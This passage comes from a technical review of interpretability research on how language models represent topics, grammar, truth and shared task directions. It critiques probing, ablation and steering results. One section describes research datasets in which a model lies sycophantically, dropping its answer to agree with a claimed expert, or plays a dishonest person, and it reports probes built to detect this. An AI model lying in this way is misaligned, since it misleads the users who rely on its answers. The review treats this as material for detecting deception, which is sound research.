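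Testing thousands of coordinates in this way is slow, so they also ranked them by a score that needs only the activations:

s = average over layers and questions of | average over tokens of h |

where h is the coordinate's value at one token. Over 100 tokens, a coordinate that is 2,000 at one token and 0 at the others scores 20, and one that is always 10 scores 10. One that is 50 at half of the tokens and −50 at the other half scores 0.

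The table compares the drop in accuracy (in percentage points) for the coordinates that did the most harm in each subject with the drop for the highest-scoring coordinates.

| Rank | Gemma, most harmful | Gemma, highest score | Qwen, most harmful | Qwen, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 51.3 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 34.6 | 49.9 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
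| 100 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The "most harmful" figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked those coordinates using the same 50 questions they used to measure the harm. Each question is worth two points, so with 2,304 coordinates, many will seem harmful by chance. The score avoids this problem because it uses separate questions. Its top coordinate still caused an 11.4-point drop for Gemma, so most of the effect at the top of the ranking is real.

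(In Qwen, the two highest-scoring coordinates cost slightly more in total than the two most harmful ones, which should be impossible. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs.)

On average, the 100 highest-scoring coordinates for a subject included 89% of the ten whose removal lowered accuracy most. A random 100 of Gemma's 2,304 coordinates would include about 4% of them. The score is therefore good at finding coordinates whose removal lowers accuracy, but this doesn't show that they are specific to the subject. Roh and colleagues call all 100 "domain-critical", although most of them have little effect on accuracy when removed one at a time.

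The results for Qwen look especially like general damage. Removing the worst coordinate for each subject reduced its average accuracy to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It is much more likely that one or two coordinates are essential for answering any question than that each of the 57 subjects depends this heavily on a coordinate of its own.

### What makes the coordinates large

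The case for specialisation also rests on the tokens that give a coordinate its highest values. Roh and colleagues averaged each token's value over all layers and highlighted three coordinates in Gemma.

*Coordinate 334* ranks first for both biology and mathematics. The published interpretation is that it marks the subject and topic, because it is high on words such as "biology", "Krebs" and "mathematics". But in a question about lipids, its value was 148 on "lipids" and 147 on "biology", compared with 121 on "the" and 116 on a question mark. Its average score for biology was 115, so it is probably large at nearly every token and only moderately larger on topic words. In all four published examples, it was about 2,044 on the start-of-text marker, which looks like a massive activation.

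*Coordinate 1046* ranks eighth for mathematics, and the paper links it to numbers and symbols. But in a question about the area of a triangle, its highest value was only 0.4, and the next nine were all negative. The score ignores sign, so 1046 probably ranks highly because it is strongly negative on most tokens, while the digits that "activate" it are tokens where it is close to zero. It does seem to distinguish digits from other tokens. However, at least on average across layers, setting it to zero changes the digits least, so the loss of accuracy may come from changes to the other tokens.

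Coordinate 2106 is the best candidate for a subject-specific coordinate. It ranks seventh for biology and is outside the top ten for mathematics. Its highest values were on words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in one question, and "acids" and "glycerol" in another, but also on "tails" and "solid". Its variance was 80 in biology questions and 34 in mathematics questions. Coordinate 1046 showed a smaller difference in the other direction, with a variance of 92 in mathematics and 60 in biology. These differences are only a matter of degree, since both coordinates still vary a lot outside their supposed subject.

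To check the pattern over many questions, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini classify the 100 tokens with the highest values for each coordinate. For coordinate 2106, it labelled 73% of the tokens from the biology questions as biology terms, while most of the tokens from the mathematics questions were general words. The labels probably exaggerate the specialisation because the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to prefer subject-specific categories. The paper also doesn't give the share of biology terms among all the tokens, which would show how many to expect from a coordinate with no preference.

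Another problem is that the prompts open by naming the subject, for example "high school biology". This information can carry over to later tokens, so a coordinate may respond to the stated subject instead of the content of the question. Removing the opening sentence would be an easy way to test this.

### Are the coordinates specific to a subject?

Biology and mathematics share eight of their ten highest-scoring coordinates, including the first four in the same order. Two random sets of ten would share 0.04 coordinates on average. Several of the shared coordinates seem to reflect the prompt's format or ordinary grammar. For example, coordinate 1645 is high on "Answer" and "questions", and coordinate 1068 is high on words such as "the" and "to".

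The same coordinate can also seem specialised in more than one subject. Roh and colleagues associate coordinate 987 with chemical substances, but it also ranks sixth for mathematics. They associate coordinate 1807 with programming, but it is also in the top ten for biology and mathematics, where its highest values are on words such as "Answer". We would expect this if coordinates carry mixtures of features, as superposition predicts.

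The paper's main control removes the coordinate that has the same rank for another, randomly chosen subject. In Gemma, removing the subject's own fifth-ranked coordinate lowered the score by 3.37 points, compared with 1.89 for the other subject's. The drops were 3.37 and 1.75 at rank 10, and 1.09 and 0.21 at rank 20. This suggests some specialisation, but the comparison leaves out the two highest ranks, where the damage is greatest. At rank 3 the drops were 5.23 and 1.86, but the paper elsewhere gives 5.23 as the drop for rank 2, so this may not be a fair comparison. For biology and mathematics, the control at rank 3 would compare coordinate 1645 with itself.

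Roh and colleagues did not try setting coordinates to their average values, a control that was informative for massive activations. Setting coordinate 334 to zero also removes its huge value on the start marker, which could disrupt the model on any subject. Replacing each value with the average for its token position would keep that constant part and remove most of the variation between texts. If accuracy then fell more on biology questions than on other subjects, that would be much better evidence for a biology coordinate.

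### Steering only the chosen coordinates

If a few coordinates hold most of what a model knows about a subject, changing only those might improve its answers more than changing all of them. To test this, Roh and colleagues calculated a steering vector v for each subject by subtracting the average activation for questions that Gemma answered wrongly from the average for those it answered correctly. They then changed the activations to

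h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v)

where m is 1 for the chosen coordinates and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Steering all the coordinates raised accuracy by an average of 1.51 points. Steering only the chosen ones raised it by 3.09 points and did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18. A sign test that ignores the ties gives a probability of about two in a million for a result this lopsided.

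But the sign test assumes a fair comparison, and this one favoured the chosen coordinates. For each subject, the researchers reported the best result on the test questions from any setting they tried. Steering all the coordinates had ten settings, one for each strength α. Steering the chosen ones had 50, because they also tried five different numbers of coordinates. With only 50 questions per subject, the best of 50 attempts will often beat the best of ten by luck. An appendix gives the results when every subject uses the same number of coordinates:

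| Coordinates steered | Average gain (points) | Better than steering all | Worse | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 | 20 | 16 | 21 |
| 200 | 1.61 | 23 | 17 | 17 |
| 300 | 1.86 | 19 | 12 | 26 |
| 400 | 1.86 | 18 | 14 | 25 |
| 500 | 2.07 | 21 | 11 | 25 |
| Best number for each subject | 3.09 | 34 | 5 | 18 |

With 100 coordinates, the sign test gives p = 0.62, and even with 500 it gives p = 0.11. There may be a small real advantage, but most of the impressive result depends on tuning each subject separately. Four other models gave similar results when tuned the same way. The subject experiments also had no controls that steered random coordinates or coordinates chosen for another subject, so they can't show that the choice of subject makes a difference.

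### Reading the subject from many coordinates

A subject can be easy to read from a whole activation even if no single coordinate stands for it. Suppose the averages for biology and law differ by a tenth of a standard deviation along each of 1,000 coordinates, with independent noise. The best guess of the subject would be right 52% of the time using one coordinate and 94% of the time using all 1,000. In Gemma, Roh and colleagues found that activations from 14 high-school subjects formed distinct clusters, though the subject names in the prompts may have helped separate them.

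The relationships between coordinates also carry information about the subject. If two coordinates are each 1 or −1 equally often in both biology and law, neither can identify the subject alone. But if they always match in biology and always differ in law, whether they match identifies the subject perfectly.

In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 coordinates per layer (they call each one a neuron). For each question, they calculated the correlation between every pair of coordinates across its tokens, then trained a linear probe on these correlations to identify which of ten subjects the question came from. This probe beat one trained on activations by 9.39% on average. Correlations don't depend on each coordinate's average over the text, so the subject must also affect how the coordinates vary together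 from token to token.

Even so, the pattern of correlations was mostly the same for every subject. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the patterns within each subject, every pair of subjects had a similarity above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering had similarities above 0.98 with one another but below 0.95 with law. The probe therefore relied on fairly small differences between subjects.

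Zheng and colleagues also looked for single coordinates that affect some subjects more than others, by fixing one at a time at values from −2 to 2. Fixing coordinate 894 in layer 12 changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in the social sciences. They call it a "STEM neuron" but describe the finding as preliminary. They picked it from a search over many coordinates, so the ratio may be smaller on new questions. A small model's answers may also be less certain in science and engineering, in which case many kinds of interference would change more answers there. Comparing coordinate 894 with others that change as many answers overall would test this.

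## What is shared across tasks and topics?

Models use some of the same directions for many tasks, and removing these directions can reduce accuracy to chance. But the number of shared directions depends on the threshold researchers choose, and some of these directions may reflect the format of the answers or an offset that hardly changes between questions. There is also good evidence that a model can have both general and specialised directions for the same property.

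### Finding directions that vary in every task

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, looked for directions that a model uses whatever task it is doing. A model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then writes its answer one token at a time. Their method, DecodeShare, uses activations from the second stage:

1. Run the model on 128 prompts from each task and collect its activations at one layer as it generates text. Keep the same number of activations for every task.

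2. Subtract each task's average activation from that task's activations.

3. Pool the results and apply PCA, keeping enough components to hold 95% of the variance.

4. Calculate each component's share of the variance in each task. A component counts as shared if it holds at least 0.1% in every task.

Shao and colleagues used eight question-answering benchmarks, on subjects such as arithmetic, science and common sense. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, 109 of the 2,989 components were shared. Three other models each had between 73 and 124 shared components.

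Two null models provide a baseline for these counts. One permutes the data within each task, which breaks the match between different tasks' components. The other applies random rotations and re-estimates the components. Both give almost no shared components. However, a random rotation of the whole space is a weak control, so the nulls show that the tasks share high-variance directions, but not that those directions have a special function.

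The count also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.01% of the variance, 2,353 components would be shared, and at 1%, only one would. The choice of tasks matters too. With 13 tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat had no components that passed the 0.1% threshold in all of them, though 35 passed in at least eight. The other three models had 56 to 122 components that passed in all 13. A component can also pass while serving mainly one task, for example by holding 40% of the variance in arithmetic and 0.1% in every other task.

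The second step is the main problem for a study of topics because it discards an offset that may carry the topic, as does subtracting each document's average in the search for slow directions. DecodeShare could therefore count a direction as shared even if the average activation along it separates arithmetic from science.

With that limitation, Shao and colleagues found little sign that tasks on similar subjects share more components. Two maths benchmarks shared 157, compared with an average of 123 for pairs from different categories. But two science benchmarks shared 117, slightly fewer than the 127 for their comparison pairs.

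### Removing the shared directions

To test whether the model uses these directions, Shao and colleagues projected them out at each step of generation, but not while the model processed the prompt. In most tests they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so badly formatted text could not count as a wrong answer.

Removing a 32-dimensional shared subspace from layer 10 of Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 28.5%. In another test, removing 48 shared directions lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points across seven benchmarks. Several scores fell to about the level of guessing. For example, accuracy on QASC, which has eight options per question, fell from 48.9% to 13.7%. Accuracy on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions did not fall, but it was only 49.6% before the removal.

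These directions hold a lot of variance, so removing them might do damage regardless of what they encode. Shao and colleagues therefore built two controls from directions that were not shared. Both produced the same average squared change to the activations as removing the shared directions. One removed the same number of directions but more strongly, and the other removed more directions, 1,843 in total.

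| Benchmark | No removal | Shared directions | Same number, stronger removal | 1,843 other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7% | 21.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4% | 27.0% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2% | 27.2% | 45.4% | 48.0% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of directions matters, as well as the size of the change.

Shao and colleagues also estimated the subspace without the task on which they tested it. On the six benchmarks used in both this test and the one with 48 directions, removing the subspace lowered accuracy by an average of 6.7 points when the tested task was left out of the estimate and 20.0 points when it was included. The two tests may differ in other ways, such as the number of directions, so this is not a clean comparison. But it suggests that the larger drop may partly reflect directions that matter mainly for the tested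 task.

### Putting the shared component back

Shao and colleagues then took the questions that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered correctly before the removal and wrongly after it. At layer 10, there were 449 such questions. Restoring the shared component at every step corrected all of them, while restoring the part of the activation outside the shared subspace corrected none.

Both results follow from arithmetic. Removal turns h into h − Ph, so adding Ph back gives h, and the model must return its original answer. Removal doesn't change the part outside the subspace, so restoring that part has no effect. The other results are more informative. Restoring the shared component at a single step corrected 85.7% of the errors, compared with 7.6% for a random vector within the shared subspace and 5.3% for patching a random subspace. The effect was less specific in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where random subspaces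 corrected 49.8%.

On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, restoring a question's own component corrected 75.1% of Llama's errors at layer 10, and using the component from a different question corrected 78.7%. The component therefore doesn't need to carry information about the particular question to correct an error. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence of a general channel for making decisions.

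An offset that is nearly the same for every question, such as a massive activation, would give the same result. DecodeShare finds its directions from centred data, but its removal step deletes the whole component along them, including the average. Replacing the component with its average would show how much of the damage comes from losing the offset. An offset probably can't explain everything, because at layer 24 a question's own component corrected 57.6% of Llama's errors and 100% of Qwen's, while components from other questions corrected only 36.4% and 24.6%.

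### Does the subspace have to come from generated text?

Shao and colleagues argue that researchers should estimate the shared subspace from activations during generation, because one estimated from the prompt has little effect. In the test with 48 directions, removing the prompt-based subspace raised average accuracy by 0.2 points. The two subspaces were almost perpendicular, with an average angle of about 80 degrees, compared with about 85 degrees for two random subspaces of this size.

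However, two other tests in the paper's appendix don't fit this conclusion. The table gives average accuracy on the five multiple-choice benchmarks that all three tests include.

| Number of directions | No removal | From generation | From the prompt | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.0% | 31.3% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| 48 | 47.4% | 22.7% | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| 126 | 49.0% | 23.0% | 21.7% | 48.5% |

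With 16 or 126 directions, removing the prompt-based subspace did as much damage as removing the other one. Removing it did no damage with 48 directions, which is between those two numbers, so the tests must differ in something other than the number of directions. Tests on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 are consistent with the original claim, since removing the prompt-based subspace changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

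The evidence is more consistent when the model has to write out a solution. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, removing 126 generation-based directions lowered accuracy from 19.6% to 0.3%, while removing the prompt-based ones left it at 19.1%.

### What the shared directions encode

To find out what the 32-dimensional subspace contains, Shao and colleagues divided it into three directions for reading out tokens and a core of 29. Accuracy was 44.9% after they removed the three directions. Removing the 29 lowered it to 27.3%, slightly more than removing all 32 did.

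They then trained probes on each part and scored them by average precision, where 1 is perfect. Probes on the core scored 0.97 for digits, 0.67 for equation symbols and 0.56 for words that mark a step of reasoning. Probes on the other three directions scored 0.13 or less on all of these. This comparison is weak because 29 directions can hold more information than three. Probes on 29 directions from outside the shared subspace would have been a better control.

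At layer 28, the shared directions aligned more closely than the other directions with the output vectors for line breaks and answer phrases, but not with those for sentiment words. This fits benchmarks that ask the model to reason and then give an answer in a fixed format. However, the directions seem to do more than select the final answer letter. Removing them during only the middle third of each GSM8K solution lowered accuracy from 25.0% to 6.2%. In a separate multiple-choice test, removing them lowered accuracy by 7.8 points when the researchers scored the full text of each option and by 11.7 points when they scored its letter. It would be useful to repeat the procedure on recipes, letters and news reports, which share the grammar of these answers but not their format.

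### Is there one direction for truth?

Another way to look for sharing is to test whether a model represents one property along the same direction in different kinds of text. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this for truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. Their domains are kinds of truth and situations in which a model lies, so they are not quite topics, but the methods would work equally well for topics.

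They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as whether one claim follows from another
- fictional, such as what happens in a novel
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

They also built two datasets about lying. One covers sycophantic lying, in which a user who claims to be an expert suggests an answer and the model lies by abandoning its earlier answer to agree. In the other, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as a lie.

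In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, linear probes trained and tested on the same domain had AUROC scores above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on the two lying datasets. A probe trained on the dishonest-person data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it usually ranked statements the wrong way round. This makes sense if it had partly learned to detect literal truth, since true statements count as lies in its training data.

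When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it worked well on each of them, about as well as the best single-domain probes. The results above therefore don't establish that sycophantic lying has its own truth direction and shares nothing with the other domains.

### Why a probe can fail to transfer

A probe can fail in a new domain even if the two domains share a direction. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every domain. The second coordinate is 10 for true statements and −10 for false ones in domain A only, and the third follows the same pattern in domain B only. Every coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 1. A probe trained on A gives the second coordinate ten times as much weight as the first. In domain B, the second coordinate is just noise, so the probe's AUROC is 0.56, while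 the first coordinate alone would score 0.92 in both domains.

Failed transfer across tasks or topics does not prove that a shared direction is absent, because the probe may have had a stronger, specialised signal to use. If a sentiment probe works on film reviews but fails on legal texts, the model may still have a sentiment direction that works on both.

But a joint probe's success does not prove that the domains share a feature either. In the same example, the sum of the second and third coordinates separates true from false almost perfectly in both domains, although each coordinate is useful in only one. The sum is a single direction, but it combines two domain-specific signals. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

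Training a model as an assistant can also change how much the domains have in common. Probes trained on the four truth types other than ethical scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 after assistant training. The result was similar in Llama 8B, but in two Qwen models it appeared only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly.

### Comparing directions by the data

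Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine between their weight vectors. This can be misleading when the data vary much more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues instead weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01, with no correlation between them. One probe has the weights (1, 10) and another has (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But the second coordinate varies so little that the two probes give each text nearly the same score, and their weighted cosine is 0.98.

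The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Ying and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the domain where they tested it. Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The weighted cosine explains well why some probes transfer and others do not, but it is less useful for predicting transfer because it needs a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain.

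Measures of overlap between subspaces also weight every direction equally, so they could have the same problem. For example, *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* reported that subspaces for different semantic domains were largely disjoint. If those subspaces differ mostly in directions along which activations vary little, they could still give similar readings on real text.

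### Separating general directions from specific ones

Training a probe on one domain usually gives a mixture of general and specialised directions. Ying and colleagues separated them with *Stratified INLP*, which applies INLP in two stages:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together, project out its direction, and repeat. This gives a set of perpendicular general directions.

2. With the general directions removed, do the same for each domain using only its own data. This gives directions specific to that domain.

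In practice, they also removed directions shared by only some domains. They removed five directions common to all domains, three common to the four truth types other than ethical, and six common to definitional, empirical and fictional truth. They then found four directions specific to each domain.

The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate across the domains. Most of the specific directions did well on their own domain and close to chance on the others. The method causes some of that contrast, because its first stage removes whatever transfers between domains. But the specific directions could not have done well on their own domains unless some domain-specific information remained. That information may not be about truth, because a language model wrote most of the true and false statements, and a specific direction may detect how that model phrased the false ones in its domain.

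They also used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Each new probe still worked on its own domain but transferred to only some of the others. Some directions are therefore shared by several domains but not all. A division into one shared subspace and one specific subspace per domain would miss these directions.

### Which directions steer better?

Ying and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions, each paired with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind. They measured the change in

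log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

The specific directions raised this by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

Specific directions therefore steered better in this test, but the test favoured them because most of them, like the test questions, came from datasets about facts. The general direction also had to cover sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues point out that the specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so a direction may steer well because it matches the test rather than because it is specific. Steering with each direction on both facts and sycophancy would separate these explanations. The result still gives another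 reason to doubt that a joint probe always finds something the model uses.

### A shared vocabulary of directions

Different computations could also share information by reading the same directions, even if those directions do not form a small subspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

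The directions come from a *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, this method calculates how a small change in the activation at one token would change the final-layer activation at that token and later ones. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J. Multiplying J by the output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some later point.

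These directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, and in the middle layers they span most of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define their *J-space* as the set of activations that combine a few of the directions, typically up to 25, with no negative weights. This set is not a subspace. In the earlier example of cooking, law and sport directions at 120 degrees in a plane, allowing only one direction at a time would give three rays. These rays span the plane, so projecting onto their span would remove nothing. For the same reason, tailcalled's overlap test could not have detected a J-space.

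In the middle layers, about 25 of the directions are active at a typical token. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance, but many different computations use them. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the component along the "France" direction with one along "China" in prompts about France, the same replacement changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. In a larger test with 16 such functions, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. The method worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

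### Is this small part special?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the rest of the activation, using questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For example, a model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must first identify the animal as a spider. They averaged activations, without using the lens, to get a vector for each intermediate concept, then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

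The part of the vector inside the J-space accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping this part for the matching part of another concept's vector changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value.

Some of this advantage is built in, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. But these intermediate words never appear in the output, and swapping them took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions for reasoning as well as for choosing its next word.

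The model does not use its language directions for every task. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore represent the language in at least one other way, which may help explain why removing a language direction often fails to change the language of the output.

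*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that we should expect something like this, because a model that calculates in several steps has to pass the intermediate results through the residual stream, probably as directions. That makes the general finding more plausible, but it doesn't imply all the properties that Gurnee and colleagues report, for example that feed-forward layers amplify the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

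The lens can also give misleading results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens could score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. Keeping only large values made the lens seem to beat its rival at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions were just nine different filler tokens, which came from GPT-2's massive activations. GPT-2 is far smaller than Sonnet 4.5 and may not have a J-space at all. The lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can name.

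### How the contents change with the topic

The J-space seems to hold much of what a model has worked out about the topic of a text. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words that the model was about to write. In ordinary documents, this most affected predictions that depended on an overall impression of the context, such as the subject of a clinical paper. The model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were more generic. Its scores on multiple-choice questions and grammar judgements hardly changed, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero under the strongest version of the intervention.

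Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and other routine information. This fits the evidence that models keep grammar partly separate from meaning, although the J-space leaves out most information of every kind.

The model also read lists of words, and a word counted as present if the lens ranked it in its top 25. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time. When they were all animals, nearly the whole set of 80 was present after the first few, including animals the model had not yet read. If the list then changed to colours, the first colour word displaced most of the animals.

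In this experiment, "shark" and "blue" have different directions, so each topic has its own. But the same feed-forward layers and attention heads can read and copy both, and only a few directions are active at once. A model can therefore have topic-specific directions without a separate block of dimensions for each topic.

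## When does a network keep information in separate subspaces?

Networks tend to keep two kinds of information in separate subspaces when the two vary independently, and to put features in the same subspace when only one of them can be active at a time. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial data, where researchers know the right answer. If large language models behave the same way, topic and grammar should have separate subspaces, and individual topics such as cooking and law should share one.

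### Tracking combinations or tracking parts

Suppose a text is about cooking, law or sport, and the next word is a noun, a verb or an adjective. A model could track the probabilities of all nine combinations, which takes eight numbers because the probabilities must add up to 1. It could also track the topic and the word class separately, using two numbers for each, or four in total.

Adam Shai and colleagues, in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call the eight-number version a *joint* representation and the four-number version a *factored* one. For N properties, or factors, with d₁, d₂, …, d_N possible values, the dimensions needed are

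joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

Ten factors with three values each would need 59,048 dimensions in joint form, far more than Llama-3-8B has, but only 20 in factored form.

A factored representation omits any correlation between the factors. Suppose the topic is equally likely to be cooking or law, and the next word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb. Topic and word class might be unrelated, or recipes might always continue with a verb and contracts with a noun. The joint representation differs between these two cases, but the factored representation is the same in both.

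Factoring loses nothing if the factors are *conditionally independent*. Shai and colleagues treat text as the output of a hidden process in which each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾. In the simplest case, its entries give the probability of producing x while moving from one hidden state to another. The factors are conditionally independent if every such matrix is a tensor product of smaller ones:

T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾

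Each entry of the large matrix is then the product of one entry from each small matrix. After each token, an ideal predictor multiplies its current probabilities by T⁽ˣ⁾ and rescales them to add up to 1. Factors that were uncorrelated before the token stay uncorrelated after it, so the predictor can update each one with its own small matrix. This holds even if the factors influence one another through the tokens they produce, because those tokens are part of the predictor's input.

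### Five hidden factors

To find out which representation a transformer learns, Shai and colleagues generated data from five independent factors, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At every step, three of the factors each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols was a single token, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The model received only arbitrary token numbers, which didn't show that each token combined five symbols.

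A joint representation of this process varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 5 × 2 = 10. Some of the 242 dimensions hold little variance, so the researchers counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, which is 135 for the joint representation and 10 for the factored one. A four-layer transformer with 120 coordinates needed about 100 components before training and 11 after. Because 120 coordinates are too few for the joint representation, the more convincing evidence comes from models with 480 coordinates, which could have held it but gave similar results.

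To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied that factor's symbols while holding the other four factors fixed, then applied PCA. After training, the dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, but together the subspaces spanned 12, so they were nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The separation began in the token vectors, before the first layer. These vectors had about 12 important directions, two for each factor with three symbols and three for each factor with four.

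The output layer may be part of the reason networks keep independent factors in separate subspaces. When factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities, so its log probability is a sum with one term per factor. The output layer adds contributions from different directions before converting them to probabilities, which suits a factored representation. Real words are not exact combinations of a topic and a word class, so this effect may be weaker in a language model. Saurez and colleagues make a related argument for real vocabularies. Because a model has far more tokens than dimensions, they expect tokens that share an attribute to share a direction for it.

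Like transformers, older recurrent networks in the same experiments came closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, although wider recurrent networks spread their variance more evenly.

### What happens when factors are correlated

Shai and colleagues first made each factor's behaviour depend on the symbols of the factors before it. This preserves conditional independence, and the models still learned factored representations. The researchers then broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens with random ones.

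A small example shows why random tokens create correlations. Suppose two independent hidden switches, A and B, are each on or off with equal probability. A token indicates the state of both, but half of the time it is random. If the token indicates that both are on, the probability that they are is 62.5%, and each of the other three combinations has a probability of 12.5%. Each switch is therefore on with a probability of 75%. A factored representation would put the probability that both are on at 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, instead of 62.5%. The switches have become correlated because finding A off would show that the token was random and therefore gave no information about B.

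The models' activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, regardless of the share of tokens that was random. They stayed there when that share was small, but when it was larger they later expanded into more dimensions, which improved the models' predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factoring, even when it makes predictions worse.

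Another explanation is that a network first learns whatever reduces the error most, then learns smaller corrections. Tracking each factor separately probably gives most of the possible improvement, and the correlations add the rest. The two explanations differ little for models trained briefly. But the later expansion matters more for a large language model trained on trillions of tokens, because the model has had plenty of time to learn the corrections.

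### Do topic and grammar meet the condition?

Topic and grammar in real text do not meet the condition exactly, but they probably come close most of the time. Ambiguous words cause some violations. Suppose a text is equally likely to be about cooking or law, and in either topic the next word is equally likely to be a noun or an auxiliary verb. The word turns out to be "will", which is equally common as an auxiliary verb in both topics and as a noun in law, but never appears as a noun in cooking. The three possible combinations are now equally likely, so cooking has a probability of one third, and so does a noun. The factored representation would multiply these probabilities and give the impossible combination, a noun in a cooking text, a probability of one ninth.

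Grammar also depends on the topic directly. Recipes contain many commands, for example, while contracts contain long conditional sentences.

These violations should mostly be brief. The correlation between two properties, measured as mutual information, can't exceed the uncertainty about either one. Once a text is clearly a contract, almost no uncertainty about the topic remains, so topic and grammar can be only weakly correlated. Similarly, the words around "will" usually settle whether it is a noun. The account predicts that topic and grammar are least separate at the start of a document and just after ambiguous words. Researchers could test this by comparing early and late tokens.

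Acevedo and colleagues removed a sentence's grammar from its activation with little harm to its meaning, and vice versa, which fits this prediction. But they used single short sentences, so they couldn't compare different points in a long text.

### Features that exclude one another

The factored account explains why independent properties should have separate subspaces, but it is less informative about how a model should arrange the many possible values of one property. On this question, Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn argue in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* that superposition depends less on how rare features are than on whether they are active together. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob, so the two features can have overlapping directions without interfering. Features that are often active together need perpendicular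 directions.

They tested this with a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, each column of W is one feature's direction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group was inactive 25% of the time and otherwise had exactly one active feature, chosen at random. Features from the same group were therefore never active together, but both groups were active at once 56% of the time.

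After training, each group occupied its own five-dimensional subspace. Directions within a group overlapped but were perpendicular to those in other groups. The network recovered all but 5.9% of the variance.

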